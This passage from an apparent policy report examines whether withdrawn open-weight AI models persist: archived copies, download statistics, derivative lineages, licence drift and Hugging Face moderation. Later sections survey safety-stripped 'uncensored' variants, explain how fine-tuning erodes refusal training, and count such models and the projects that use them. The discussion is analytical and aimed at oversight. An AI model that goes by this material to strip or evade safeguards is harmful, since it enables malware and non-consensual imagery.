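Access to models through a service is far less durable. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) tested fifteen models through online services between 30 May and 11 June 2026, then tried to query them again. By 17 August, ten were no longer available at their endpoints, the addresses where a provider answers requests, though any open-weight models among them could still exist as files. This study and the two deletion studies measure different things over different periods, but this one found a loss of two-thirds in under three months, while the other two found losses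 of a few per cent over years.

### Storage, labels and software

A copy survives only if somebody stores it. At the usual 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the largest LLaMA takes up about 130 GB, which fits on a cheap disk. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, so fewer hobbyists will keep several models of that size. BitTorrent doesn't remove the need for storage, because a link works only while people with the complete files keep sharing them.

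Compression makes storage cheaper. At 4 bits per weight, the trillion-parameter model shrinks to about half a terabyte and keeps most of its abilities. But the rounding is irreversible, so someone who saves only the compressed version can't recover the original. The compressed version may be good enough to use but a poor starting point for later models. Horwitz and colleagues found that 99.41% of the compressed models on Hugging Face had no models derived from them, which they explain by developers' preference for the more accurate original. If the original were gone, some developers would presumably build on the compressed version.

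People also have to be able to tell which model a file contains. Nobody searching for WizardLM-2 by name, for example, would have found OctoAI's version. Over 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documentation, and Horwitz and colleagues call such models "lost" even though anyone can download them. *TensorDex* (2026) examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on the site in March 2026 and found that 74.2% had no label for their model family. Among the most downloaded fifth, 54.3% had none. Labels can also be wrong, because users copy them from other repositories.

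This kind of loss affects people unequally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) argues that removal by hosting sites makes copies hard for some people to find and is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. A determined user can ask around or compare files to find a copy stored under a name they don't know, but everyone else effectively loses access to it.

Finally, weights do nothing without software that can read them. *A Use Case Lens on Digital Cultural Heritage* (2025) notes that preserving AI means preserving both the model and the programs it depends on, such as PyTorch, and describes the work so far as modest. Particle physicists have thought about this more than most, because they must be able to repeat an analysis many years later. The *Les Houches guide to reusable ML models in LHC analyses* (2023) warns that relying on outside software libraries can threaten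 long-term stability. It recommends depositing trained models in Zenodo, a public archive based at the physics laboratory CERN. *Enabling stable preservation of ML algorithms in high-energy physics with petrifyML* (2025) presents a tool that converts old models to ordinary Python or C++ code or to a common exchange format.

Many of the physicists' models are far simpler than a chatbot, and the most popular language models have so many users that somebody will probably maintain the software that runs them. An obsolete format is also less serious than a missing file. A programmer can write new software to run a model if its weights and a description of its structure survive, but few people would do that for a model they don't much want.

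### The calls to archive Hugging Face

Whether copies survive depends largely on a single hosting company. A review of 89 models for analysing satellite and map data, *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), found almost all of them on GitHub but only 1.6% in a permanent archive with a fixed identifier. It warns that owners can delete repositories or make them private. The main site for AI models in general is Hugging Face, where the replacement copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 were also posted.

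In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), said in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the site holds more than 3 million models and promised that it would stay open to every model builder and to rival hardware. In *Open Source AI Models Change Hands in Nvidia's $12.9B Deal*, Under30CEO expects the sale to close in the first half of 2027 and advises start-ups to copy the weights they rely on before then, because later management could revise the promise.

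In November the advice became more urgent. Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late* reports that a technology blogger called Da7em told people to download the models they cared about from Hugging Face while they could. He predicted that the site would shut down if Huang lost his job at Nvidia. The company's board had just opened an investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang, although it also expressed confidence in him. Da7em recommended saving 4-bit versions to fit more models on a disk, and keeping models even if they were too large for one's current computer to run. Some Reddit users already favoured personal archives, while others thought the fears were exaggerated because Nvidia also profits from open models. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, replied, "We're not going anywhere!"

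Little evidence supports the prediction, but the calls show that some users of open models believe someone has to make copies for the models to survive. It is not known how many people followed the advice. Da7em listed Ornith 9B, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3. At least the last three come from well-known developers whose models many people already have. If Hugging Face did close, the models lost would mainly be undocumented ones that nobody had listed.

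## Whether surviving copies are used

Premise 4 is that people use the copies that survive a withdrawal. It is harder to check than premise 3 because nobody counts how often people run open-weight models on their own machines. Researchers mostly rely on download counts and records from companies that run models for customers.

### Available and accessible

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes available models from accessible ones. A model is available once its developer has released it, and accessible to people who have what they need to use it. The paper groups those needs into resourcing (hardware, storage and money), technical usability (software and skill) and utility (what the model can do for a given user and how well its documentation explains it).

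How accessible a model is depends on more than whether people can download it. In early 2025 anyone could download DeepSeek v3, but running it locally took at least $256,000 worth of processors. Nobody could download GPT-4, but people with no technical training used it through a website. Most users of DeepSeek v3 presumably also relied on a company to run it for them. DeepSeek itself charged $1.10 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), while OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-4.

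Who can use a published model depends on interfaces as much as on hardware. Solaiman and colleagues give the example of deepfake apps, which put a simple interface on top of an image model. Such apps let many more people use a published model than could run it themselves. People have used deepfake apps to make sexual images of others without their consent, and both the users and the victims have included minors.

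A model can also become less accessible while its files stay online. Companies that run open models for customers face the same serving costs as the developers of closed ones, so they have a reason to drop models that get few requests. Once they drop a model, only people with suitable hardware can use it. For ordinary users, this is close to a withdrawal if the model is the size of DeepSeek v3, but it changes little if the model fits on a laptop.

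### Five years of downloads from Hugging Face

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) contains the longest record of demand for open models, covering weekly Hugging Face downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. The team, which includes four Hugging Face employees, puts the site's size at over 2 million models and 1.7 billion downloads. But they give a higher figure, 2.2 billion downloads, for only the 851,000 models they analysed, so the two totals must come from different dates or counting rules.

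To clean the data, the team counted at most one download per user per day, so that a program repeatedly fetching the same file would not inflate the count. They dropped every model with fewer than 200 total downloads, which removed more than half the models but only 2.4% of the downloads. For most of their results, they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old.

The age limit is reasonable because software often downloads old models automatically without anyone using them. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads Meta's tiny OPT-125M as part of its automated tests. But the limit also excludes people who do use old models, and they are the ones who matter for premise 4. A later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* includes results without the limit, in which older models for analysing text and images account for a visibly larger share of downloads.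 No one can tell from the logs how many of those downloads were made by people rather than automated software.

Downloads are concentrated in a small share of models. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, cites Hugging Face's own summer 2026 report, in which 1.5% of model repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads and 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. In the data of Longpre and colleagues, the million or so models with fewer than 200 downloads average roughly fifty each. Users have almost completely ignored most published models without anyone having to withdraw them.

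Small models also get most of the downloads. Among models of known size, those with under a billion parameters (weights) account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those with over 100 billion account for 1%. Many of the small models sort text or convert it into numbers for a search engine. Total downloads are therefore a poor measure of how much people use the large, capable models that worry regulators.

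The leading developers have changed several times. Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60% of downloads. Then the image generator Stable Diffusion appeared, and hobbyists and online communities began adapting it in large numbers. Developers outside the top twenty went from about 20% of downloads to more than half. By 2025 the three American companies had become marginal, while DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family had 14% of downloads of models from the past year.

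Longpre and colleagues measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. The index is 1 for a monopoly and 0.01 for a hundred equal competitors. By this measure, concentration fell steeply, then started to rise again in 2025. The age limit guarantees some turnover among models, since no model can stay on top for more than a year, but not among developers.

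The other group to gain was the repackagers, who compress and convert other people's models to run on ordinary computers. Three of them, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, account for over 22% of recent downloads. Their users never need to visit the original developer's page and might not notice if the developer deleted it.

### Adoption curves

A model's popularity over time could indicate how long a withdrawn model would stay in use. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, borrowed a formula that other researchers had developed for citations of scientific papers, which also tend to come in a burst and then tail off. They fitted it mainly to the number of fine-tuned versions that people had made of each model, because Hugging Face doesn't publish past download counts. The formula is

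c(t) = m × (e^(λ·Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1)

Here c(t) is the total number of fine-tuned versions t months after release, and m is a scaling constant, which they set to 1. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The other three parameters differ from model to model:

- Relative fitness, λ, is the model's overall appeal. As t grows, Φ approaches 1, so the total approaches a ceiling of e^λ − 1.
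- Immediacy, μ, is about timing. Φ reaches one half after e^μ months, so a smaller μ means earlier adoption.
- Longevity, σ, determines how slowly interest dies away. With a large σ, people continue to adapt the model for a long time.

For OPT-125M, the model in vLLM's tests, the fit gives λ = 9.2155, μ ≈ 0 and σ = 1.4702. After one month, ln t is 0 and Φ is 0.5, so the total is e^4.608 − 1, or about 99 fine-tuned versions. The total rises to about 3,600 after six months, 6,600 after a year and 8,700 after two years, and approaches a ceiling near 10,050. New versions appear fastest around the fourth month, at about 800 a month, and the rate falls to about 330 a month after one year and below 90 after two. The second-year decline is roughly 10% a month, which corresponds to g = 0.9 in the earlier model of a filter with partial coverage.

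However, the formula levels off whatever the data look like, so it can't be evidence that interest fades. It also fits many models badly. Bhandari and colleagues report that it failed for ten of the fifty models with the most fine-tuned versions. Some of the remaining fits are absurd. The one for Qwen1.5-0.5B implies a ceiling of about 1.7 billion fine-tuned versions, several hundred times the number of models on Hugging Face.

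They also used the formula with twenty days of data to forecast that DeepSeek-R1 would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 prominent open language models, and all the Chinese ones it tracks had together reached only 1.15 billion downloads by March 2026, more than a year after R1 came out. The curves describe how interest in a model often develops, but they can't be used to predict when people will stop using a particular one.

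### Open and closed models in paid use

Companies that run models for customers can count tokens, which measure use more directly than downloads do. According to a 2025 working paper by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, which the later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* cites, closed models had 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. If both figures are right, closed models earned nearly five times as much per unit of use as open models, and open models' share of revenue greatly understates their share of use.

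More recent figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that Chinese models processed 34.25 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 3 to 9 August 2026, compared with 9.17 trillion for American models. Several of the most used Chinese models have published weights, so open models may well handle most of OpenRouter's traffic. But the figures are grouped by country and don't separate open models from closed ones, and some American models are open too.

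OpenRouter's customers are also a poor sample of everyone who pays for AI. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data because it covers a limited range of models and users and favours models that customers can't get elsewhere. A company that wants only OpenAI's models can buy access directly from OpenAI, so the closed share of the whole market is probably higher than on OpenRouter, but there is no good figure for 2026.

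For premise 4, the use of open models through hosting companies is less worrying than their use on private machines. A regulator can find the hosting companies and order them to drop a model. Use on private machines escapes this control, and token counts don't include it.

### Downloads in 2026

Reports from 2026 disagree about what Alibaba's figure of 3 billion downloads covers. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's open models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, while CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from China's trade promotion council, describes the 3 billion as a cumulative total across all platforms. It says that Qwen had about 2.045 billion downloads on Hugging Face in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. CCPIT's version is more plausible because it separates the Hugging Face count from the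 company's total. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *China câștigă teren în cursa AI* (2026) adds a figure of 329 million for OpenAI.

Download figures can vary greatly with the counting rules. *Economies of Open Intelligence* puts China's share of recent downloads at 17.1%. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* cites the same project but gives 44.2%. It also reports 2.7 billion downloads for China, more than the paper counts for all countries over five years. The figures probably differ because the project's public dashboard uses less thoroughly deduplicated data.

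Even a perfect count of downloads would be a poor measure of use. If each user is counted at most once a day, a test server that fetches a model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a company that serves a million customers from one saved copy adds one. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) mentions coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, as a growing source of traffic. Download counts can also understate use. Lambert and Brand point out that cloud companies keep their own copies and that people also download models from other sites, such as ModelScope. Files that people pass directly to each other aren't recorded anywhere, and the number of copies running at any moment is unknown.

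The later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* acknowledges that its history leaves out models that had been removed or made private by the time the team collected the data. If a developer deleted a popular model before then, the dataset has no record of the original's downloads and includes only the re-uploaded copies.

Lambert and Brand nevertheless find that the available measures of use correlate strongly with downloads and show the same trends. That may be true of broad comparisons, such as China against the United States, but downloads and use of a single model family can move in opposite directions.

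### Llama faded, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 did not

Meta's Llama models were the most popular open language models for much of 2024. In January 2025 they accounted for 37.4% of the tokens that OpenRouter's customers used on its ten leading open models. A year later their share was zero, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi led with 31.1% and 27.2%. Meta had not withdrawn Llama, but customers had found models they preferred, and switching on a service like OpenRouter takes little effort.

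Zero here means only that no Llama model was in the top ten. Lambert and Brand also found that Llama's cumulative downloads rose from 323.7 million in September 2025 to 476.0 million in March 2026, or about 25 million a month. Some of these downloads must be automated, and others probably come from people who run a small Llama model on their own computer and see no reason to replace it. The paying customers left within a year, but it is unclear how many other users left.

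Copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the image generator that Runway withdrew in August 2024, were widely downloaded over the following year. Longpre and colleagues rank the models that appeared on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025 by their share of downloads. DeepSeek-R1 is first with 2.8%, stable-diffusion-v1-5 is second with 2.4%, and stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive is fifth with 1.1%. The original Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022, so the latter two must be re-uploads. Together they had more downloads than DeepSeek-R1.

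This is the best evidence for premise 4, because it concerns a model that the developer actually withdrew. It doesn't show why people wanted the copies. Many users may have wanted explicit images, which mainstream services generally refuse to produce. But hobbyists also had large collections of artistic styles for Stable Diffusion models, and programs that switched from the deleted address to a re-upload would have kept downloading the model even if no one had taken a new interest in it. Comparing it with an image model of similar age and size that can't produce explicit images would help separate these explanations.

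Still, the two kinds of model should fare differently. A newer model can replace Llama for summarising documents, but no mainstream service will make sexual images of a real person. Someone who wants those will switch from an old open model only to another open model that will make them. Such models do appear, so even here a particular model may fall out of use as its users switch to a replacement.

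### How far market rejection still works

Market rejection still works well for general-purpose models after their weights are published. Most published models never find users, and even a leading one can lose its paying customers within a year. By 2026, an ordinary chatbot from 2024 would have lost nearly all its users without government action.

Users abandon a model because something else is cheaper or better, and rarely because the model is dangerous. A regulator who has found a dangerous ability in a capable new model would most want to withdraw it just when it attracts the most users, and waiting for them to switch could take a year or more. Even after they switch, anyone who has kept the files can start using the model again.

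Market rejection is least useful against models that do harm with few users. A hundred and fifty people using a specialised model for blackmail can hurt many victims, but a model with 150 downloads would fall below the threshold at which Longpre and colleagues start counting.

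## What derived models inherit

Premise 5 is that the copies in use shape later models, because people build on them. People do build on published models, including some that have since disappeared from Hugging Face. But a derived model extends a rejected model's influence only if it keeps the trait that led to the rejection. A small model fine-tuned to sort customer emails may be harmless even if it descends from a dangerous one.

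### Family trees on Hugging Face

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Each model has structured metadata that can list its licence, task, languages and parent, and about two-thirds also have a model card, a page of documentation. The paper uses the parent entries to draw family trees, with an original model at the root and its fine-tuned, compressed and adapted versions below it.

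The tree for Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, contains 147 models over five generations. IBM's original has eighteen children, thirteen of them compressed versions and five fine-tuned. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, have children of their own. Some other lineages on the site are nearly 40 generations deep.

Derivation can continue for many rounds, but most users choose original models or models derived directly from them. Longpre and colleagues found that 7% of downloads go to models two or more rounds of derivation away from an original.

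### Why siblings resemble each other more than their parent

To measure family resemblance, Laufer and colleagues turned each model's metadata into a list of numbers, one for each term. The number is how often the term appears in that model's metadata, divided by the share of all models whose metadata contains it, so rare terms count for more. The similarity of two models with lists a and b is then

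similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

This measure is 1 if the two use the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if they share no terms. The team applied it to pairs of models linked by fine-tuning, and left out compressed versions and adapters because other models are rarely derived from them.

Related models were much more alike than random pairs, and similarity generally fell as more generations separated two models. Surprisingly, siblings (two models fine-tuned from the same parent) resembled each other more than either resembled the parent.

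Random changes would make siblings less similar to each other than to their parent. Suppose a parent's metadata consists of three equally weighted terms, A, B and C. One child replaces A with X and the other replaces B with Y. Each child shares two of three terms with the parent, a similarity of 2/3, but the children share only C, a similarity of 1/3. If both children instead replace A with X, their similarity to the parent is still 2/3, but they are identical to each other. Siblings can therefore be closer to each other than to their parent if the people who fine-tune models tend to make the same changes.

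Original models often list many languages, while their descendants list one or a few, usually including English. A parent's model card is on average about twice as long as its child's. The stated task changes in 23% of cases, typically from a general one, such as filling in missing words, to a more specialised one, such as classification. Licences also become more permissive.

All of this evidence comes from what people wrote about the models. Laufer and his co-authors did not run the models, and two with identical metadata could respond very differently to a request for malware. A shorter list of languages may only mean that the person who fine-tuned the model tested it in English. Some of the resemblance between siblings may also come from record-keeping. Siblings' metadata lists the same parent, while the parent's own metadata does not, and about 30% of derivatives have model cards with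 wording such as "automatically generated".

The paper attributes the shared changes to environmental pressures, such as a market for English-language products, but these pressures don't necessarily act through selection. If everyone who fine-tunes a model makes the same change, a trait can spread through the family even if models with it have no more successors than models without it.

### Licence terms

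Some developers want derivatives to inherit the original model's licence. Google's licence for Gemma requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, which forbids uses such as making pornography. If such terms reached every descendant, developers would keep some legal control over their models after release.

Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 links between parent and child models. The licence changed in 14.98% of them, or about 48,000. If that share of lineages lost the original licence at every step, only 44% would still have it after five generations. When Gemma's licence changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, permissive licences without Gemma's restrictions. To test whether the changes had a direction, the team ranked the twenty most common licences in the order that best fitted the changes. This ranking accounted for 84%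 of them, compared with roughly half if they had been random.

Not every licence change breaks the original terms. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) lists the combinations that do, such as replacing a non-commercial licence with one that permits commercial use, or replacing a licence that has behavioural restrictions with one that doesn't. The 15% covers all licence changes, so the share of derivatives that violate the original terms is probably lower.

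Software that uses a model seems to comply with the model's licence even less often. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, examined 362,424 links between models and the software projects that run them, and judged that 35.5% broke the model's licence. The estimate depends heavily on the rules used to judge violations, and was 3.2% under a set from the European Commission and 1.1% under rules from an earlier study.

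Most of the gap comes from software with a permissive licence that uses a model with a special machine-learning licence. Without these cases, Jewitt's figure would be about 5%. These special licences often require software to include the model's original terms, even if the programmer's code has a different licence, and rules written for ordinary software don't cover this. Jewitt and colleagues also estimate that choosing another licence would fix 86.4% of the conflicts. People could still use the models as before if the licence changed.

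Licence losses add up along the supply chain. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) followed chains from a dataset through a model to an application and found that 37.5% dropped at least one type of licence on the way. It advises rights holders to supplement labels with contracts or restricted downloads. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked 462 permissively labelled items from major organisations on Hugging Face and found that only seven included both the licence text and a copyright notice. None of Google's 116 items or Meta's 133 included both.

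Many models have no restrictions to pass on. Apache 2.0 and MIT make up most of the licences that Laufer and colleagues recorded. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found rules on acceptable use for only about a fifth of the models it examined. Licences are therefore a weak way to control derived models, even setting aside who would enforce them.

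### Missing parents

A developer who wants to enforce a licence first has to find the derivatives. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) found that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face had no information about their origin. Without this information, a company that downloads a model can't check whether the stated licence conflicts with the parent's, and a regulator who withdraws a model can't list its descendants. The 15% rate of licence change may also underestimate the rate for all derivatives, because people who omit a parent's name are plausibly less careful about its licence.

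The weights themselves contain some of the missing information. Fine-tuning usually moves a model only a short way from its starting point, so Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen measured the distance between two models u and v as

d(u, v) = (1/L) × Σ ‖uₗ − vₗ‖

where L is the number of layers and uₗ and vₗ are the weights in layer l. In a test family of 21 models, this distance matched the number of steps between two models almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99). It doesn't reveal which model came first, because the distance from u to v is the same as the distance from v to u. For that they used another regularity. The number of extreme weights tends to grow during general training and shrink during specialised fine-tuning, so of two related fine-tuned models, the one with more extreme weights is probably the parent. An algorithm then finds the family tree that best fits both clues.

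The method would help an investigator who already suspects that one model derives from another. Mapping the whole site is harder because two million models form about two trillion pairs, although differences in structure immediately rule out most of them. Merged models are another problem because they have more than one parent and so don't fit into a tree.

### Safety behaviour after fine-tuning

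Developers usually train a language model to refuse some harmful requests before they publish it. Fine-tuning can weaken this training even when nobody intends it to. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites several studies in which fine-tuning, including benign fine-tuning, brought out harmful behaviour in models that were relatively safe when released. One is Qi and colleagues' 2023 paper, "Fine-tuning aligned language models compromises safety, even when users do not intend to!"

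These studies establish that ordinary fine-tuning can cause the loss, but not how often it does so among published derivatives. Testing them all would be laborious. According to *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), Hugging Face hosted 700,000 language models in June 2024, and each takes at least ten minutes to install. Just installing them all on a single machine would take over thirteen years.

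They therefore inferred each model's safety from the models and data it came from. They built a network of 17,104 language models and the datasets behind them, labelled a small number by hand, and trained a program to label the rest from their descriptions and relationships. A model is suspect, for example, if its parent doesn't refuse harmful requests and its training data consisted of toxic text. The program identified 11,598 models as uncensored, meaning they lack proper safeguards. The team tested a random sample of 84 of these, and all were uncensored, so false alarms are probably rare (below about 4%). The test didn't measure how many uncensored models the program missed.

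A program can predict from a model's relatives whether it lacks safeguards, which suggests that derived models often inherit the lack. Someone who fine-tunes an uncensored model for another purpose has no reason to add refusals, and fine-tuning a cautious model can remove them by accident. If both are common, safety training will wear away over successive generations of models unless people deliberately renew it. Developers can also try to make safeguards resist later changes, but *Open Technical Problems* predicts that this will only make removing them harder.

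### Counts of safety-stripped variants

Other people deliberately alter a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. The resulting derivative is called a safety-stripped variant. The count of 11,598 is too broad to measure these variants because it includes original models that never had safeguards, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which alone had more than 19 million downloads. Two other surveys looked for deliberate changes.

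Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for terms that people use to advertise uncensored variants of models and, by 9 September 2025, had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts. The number of new repositories each month rose quickly in late 2024 and then seemed to slow. He also gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five ordinary ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the ordinary ones with 19.2%. Smaller modified models sometimes complied as often as much larger ones. The large difference between modified and ordinary models suggests that the labels are mostly accurate, though he chose the 20 to represent the main model families, so they are not a random sample.

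10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers January 2024 to early March 2026. It counts 3,471 original safety-stripped models and 8,164 repackaged copies, mostly compressed versions for home computers. About 89 new originals appeared each month until November 2025, when a free tool made them much easier to produce, and about 338 a month afterwards. The number of accounts producing them rose from roughly 640 to at least 1,055. The slowdown that Sokhansanj saw in 2025 evidently didn't last. The totals are approximate because GPT-5 alone sorted the models into categories and nobody checked the results by hand.

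The 8,608 variants Sokhansanj counted made up about 0.4% of the models on Hugging Face at the time. Together they had 43.1 million recorded downloads, slightly more than the 38.4 million for one ordinary Qwen model.

Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) calls it difficult to get a full picture of how people use models that run on their own computers, but public software gives some indication. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub that use or recommend safety-stripped models, and classified 25% as explicitly malicious. The rest could have legitimate or harmful uses. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37% of all the projects.

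### Distillation

Every derivative described so far contains some of its parent's weights, perhaps compressed or altered, but distillation doesn't copy any. A developer sends one model a large number of requests and trains another on the answers.

Some models have one ancestor by weights and another by distillation. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B by fine-tuning one of Meta's Llama models on answers from R1. The model's weights descend from Llama, but much of its reasoning behaviour comes from R1. A family tree based on weights would leave out R1.

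Closed models can have descendants of this kind too. If Michael Kratsios was right that Moonshot used distillation to train Kimi K3, and the original was a closed model, then anyone can now download a model trained on the answers of one whose weights were never public. The original model's developer could withdraw it to prevent Moonshot from collecting new answers, but that would not affect the answers Moonshot had already saved or the model it had trained on them.

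Distillation weakens the contrast between open and closed models. When OpenAI retires a model or a government suspends one, use of that model stops, but its influence continues in any model that learned from its answers. Some contrast remains, however. A distilled model learns only from the answers its developer collected, so it may lack abilities that those answers didn't show. It can also acquire the original's skills without its caution if the answers included few refusals. The developer of a closed model can also look for and block suspicious accounts, which the publisher of an open one can't do.

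Distillation is also harder to trace than fine-tuning. A distilled model has its own weights, so comparing them with the original model's doesn't help, and *Don't Trust the Label* cites a figure that only 7.1% of Hugging Face models declare their training datasets. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* lists models distilled from an open-weight model's outputs as possible derivative works, but notes that the boundaries are much less clear than for software. A licence covering distilled models would be difficult to enforce without evidence of where their training examples came from.

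### Selection or unremoved variation

Selection favours unsafe models only if safety-stripped variants get more successors than comparable models that still refuse. The existence of thousands of these variants doesn't by itself show that they do.

New variants rose from 89 to 338 a month after a tool made them easier to produce, so this looks like an increase in variation. Demand had started growing earlier. According to 10a Labs, new GitHub projects using these models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025, and growth began accelerating in mid-2025, before the tool existed. The projects relied heavily on a few easy-to-install models, so convenience may have mattered more than how rarely a model refused.

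Some of the copying deliberately favours unsafe models. One account chose what to repackage by looking for terms such as "uncensored" in models' names and descriptions. A commercial service paid for its own safety-stripped model, which other people then repackaged 73 times. Another prolific account, however, had converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, and the safety-stripped ones among them were incidental.

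Some variants are also much more successful than others. The average original led to 2.4 repackaged copies, but one producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800, or more than nine each. Selection works on such differences, but they may reflect the producer's reputation or the popularity of the underlying models. Repackaged copies also matter more for how widely a model is used than for how many later models descend from it, since almost nobody builds on compressed models.

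A better test would pair derivatives of the same parent that are similar in age, size and ability, one with safeguards and one without, and count the models people later build from each. None of the surveys does this. Laufer's family trees record ancestry but not behaviour, Sokhansanj measured behaviour in only 20 modified models, and 10a Labs counted copies without a comparison group of ordinary models.

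Commercial hosting suggests that the general market doesn't favour these variants. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among the 529 available through OpenRouter. The evidence fits a small group of users who prefer models that don't refuse, within a much larger market that mostly ignores such models. Each variant needs only a few people to keep using or copying it, so a regulator can expect the variants to persist, although they probably won't dominate the population of models.

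## Hosting platforms as a filter

A safety-stripped model can persist with few users partly because people can easily find and download it, usually through a hosting platform such as Hugging Face. A platform can't recall copies that people already have, but it strongly influences what newcomers find.

A hosting platform can restrict what people upload, remove files after complaints, attach conditions to downloads and choose what appears first in its search results. Payment firms can influence all of these decisions by threatening to stop processing the platform's payments.

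### Hugging Face's content policy

Hugging Face's current content policy dates from 10 April 2025. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an independent archive of the text, had recorded no changes by 21 October 2026. The policy bans illegal content, all sexual content involving minors, and sexual content created without explicit consent. ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations* reproduces the clauses on hacking, which cover content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. Before uploading any content, users must also take steps to minimise the risk that it could help someone generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material.

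Hugging Face can remove or block a file and suspend or close the uploader's account. It also reserves the right to act against material outside the listed categories. An uploader who disagrees can complain to the company or go to a certified dispute-settlement body.

The hacking clauses are easier to apply to a virus than to a language model. A model that never refuses will write malware for anyone who asks, but its maker may not have designed it for that or any other particular purpose. Whether such a model breaks the rules depends on how the company's staff interpret the word "designed".

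Hugging Face's staff rely heavily on users to report violations. According to the company's *Moderation* page, a user who reports a repository chooses a reason and writes a description, which opens a public discussion. Reports about comments go to the moderation team. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) says users and repository owners should resolve conflicts together, with the company "intervening only when necessary". That suits a dispute about a badly documented dataset. But a woman who finds a model of herself may need to email the company instead, because a public report would put her complaint in front of the person who uploaded the model and show other visitors what it is for.

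Hugging Face staff have not always made consistent decisions. In 2022, before the company had a policy that covered the case, employees blocked access to GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from 4chan. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* describes how a co-founder later removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping's voice. He cited rules against impersonation without consent and against political uses of the underlying software, but models that imitated Joe Biden's voice in essentially the same way stayed up.

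Hugging Face is more systematic about malware hidden in model files. Australia's eSafety Commissioner notes in *Hugging Face* that a partner company, Protect AI, scans models for malicious code, and that users can see the results before downloading. Some malware still gets through. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site in November 2026 and found five containing a trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of the victim's computer. People had downloaded them 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them.

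One researcher could check the entire site, so its size doesn't prevent automatic enforcement, at least against things that a program can recognise in a file. Hugging Face also has a stronger motive to look for trojans than for models that make sexual images of strangers, because trojans harm the people who download models from it, while the images harm people who may never have visited the site.

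### Gates and search rankings

A gated download requires the user to accept conditions or obtain approval before getting the files. Meta's original release of LLaMA worked this way, and the model leaked within a week. A gate controls who can download a model from the official page, but anyone who downloads it can share the files.

Some gates barely restrict downloads even from a model's official page. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, describes a version of the Chinese language model GLM-5.3 whose uploader had removed its safeguards and then required users to accept conditions before downloading it. Having to accept conditions won't stop someone who is planning a crime. Approval after an identity check would stop more people, but someone would have to do the checks, and uploaders who want their models to spread have little reason to.

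Search rankings affect many more people, because most visitors don't arrive with an exact address. In spring 2026, attackers copied the description of a new OpenAI model, Privacy Filter, and attached malware to the copy. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the fake reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours, before Hugging Face disabled it. The attackers had probably inflated both numbers. A ranking based on popularity can therefore promote a file that the platform's rules forbid.

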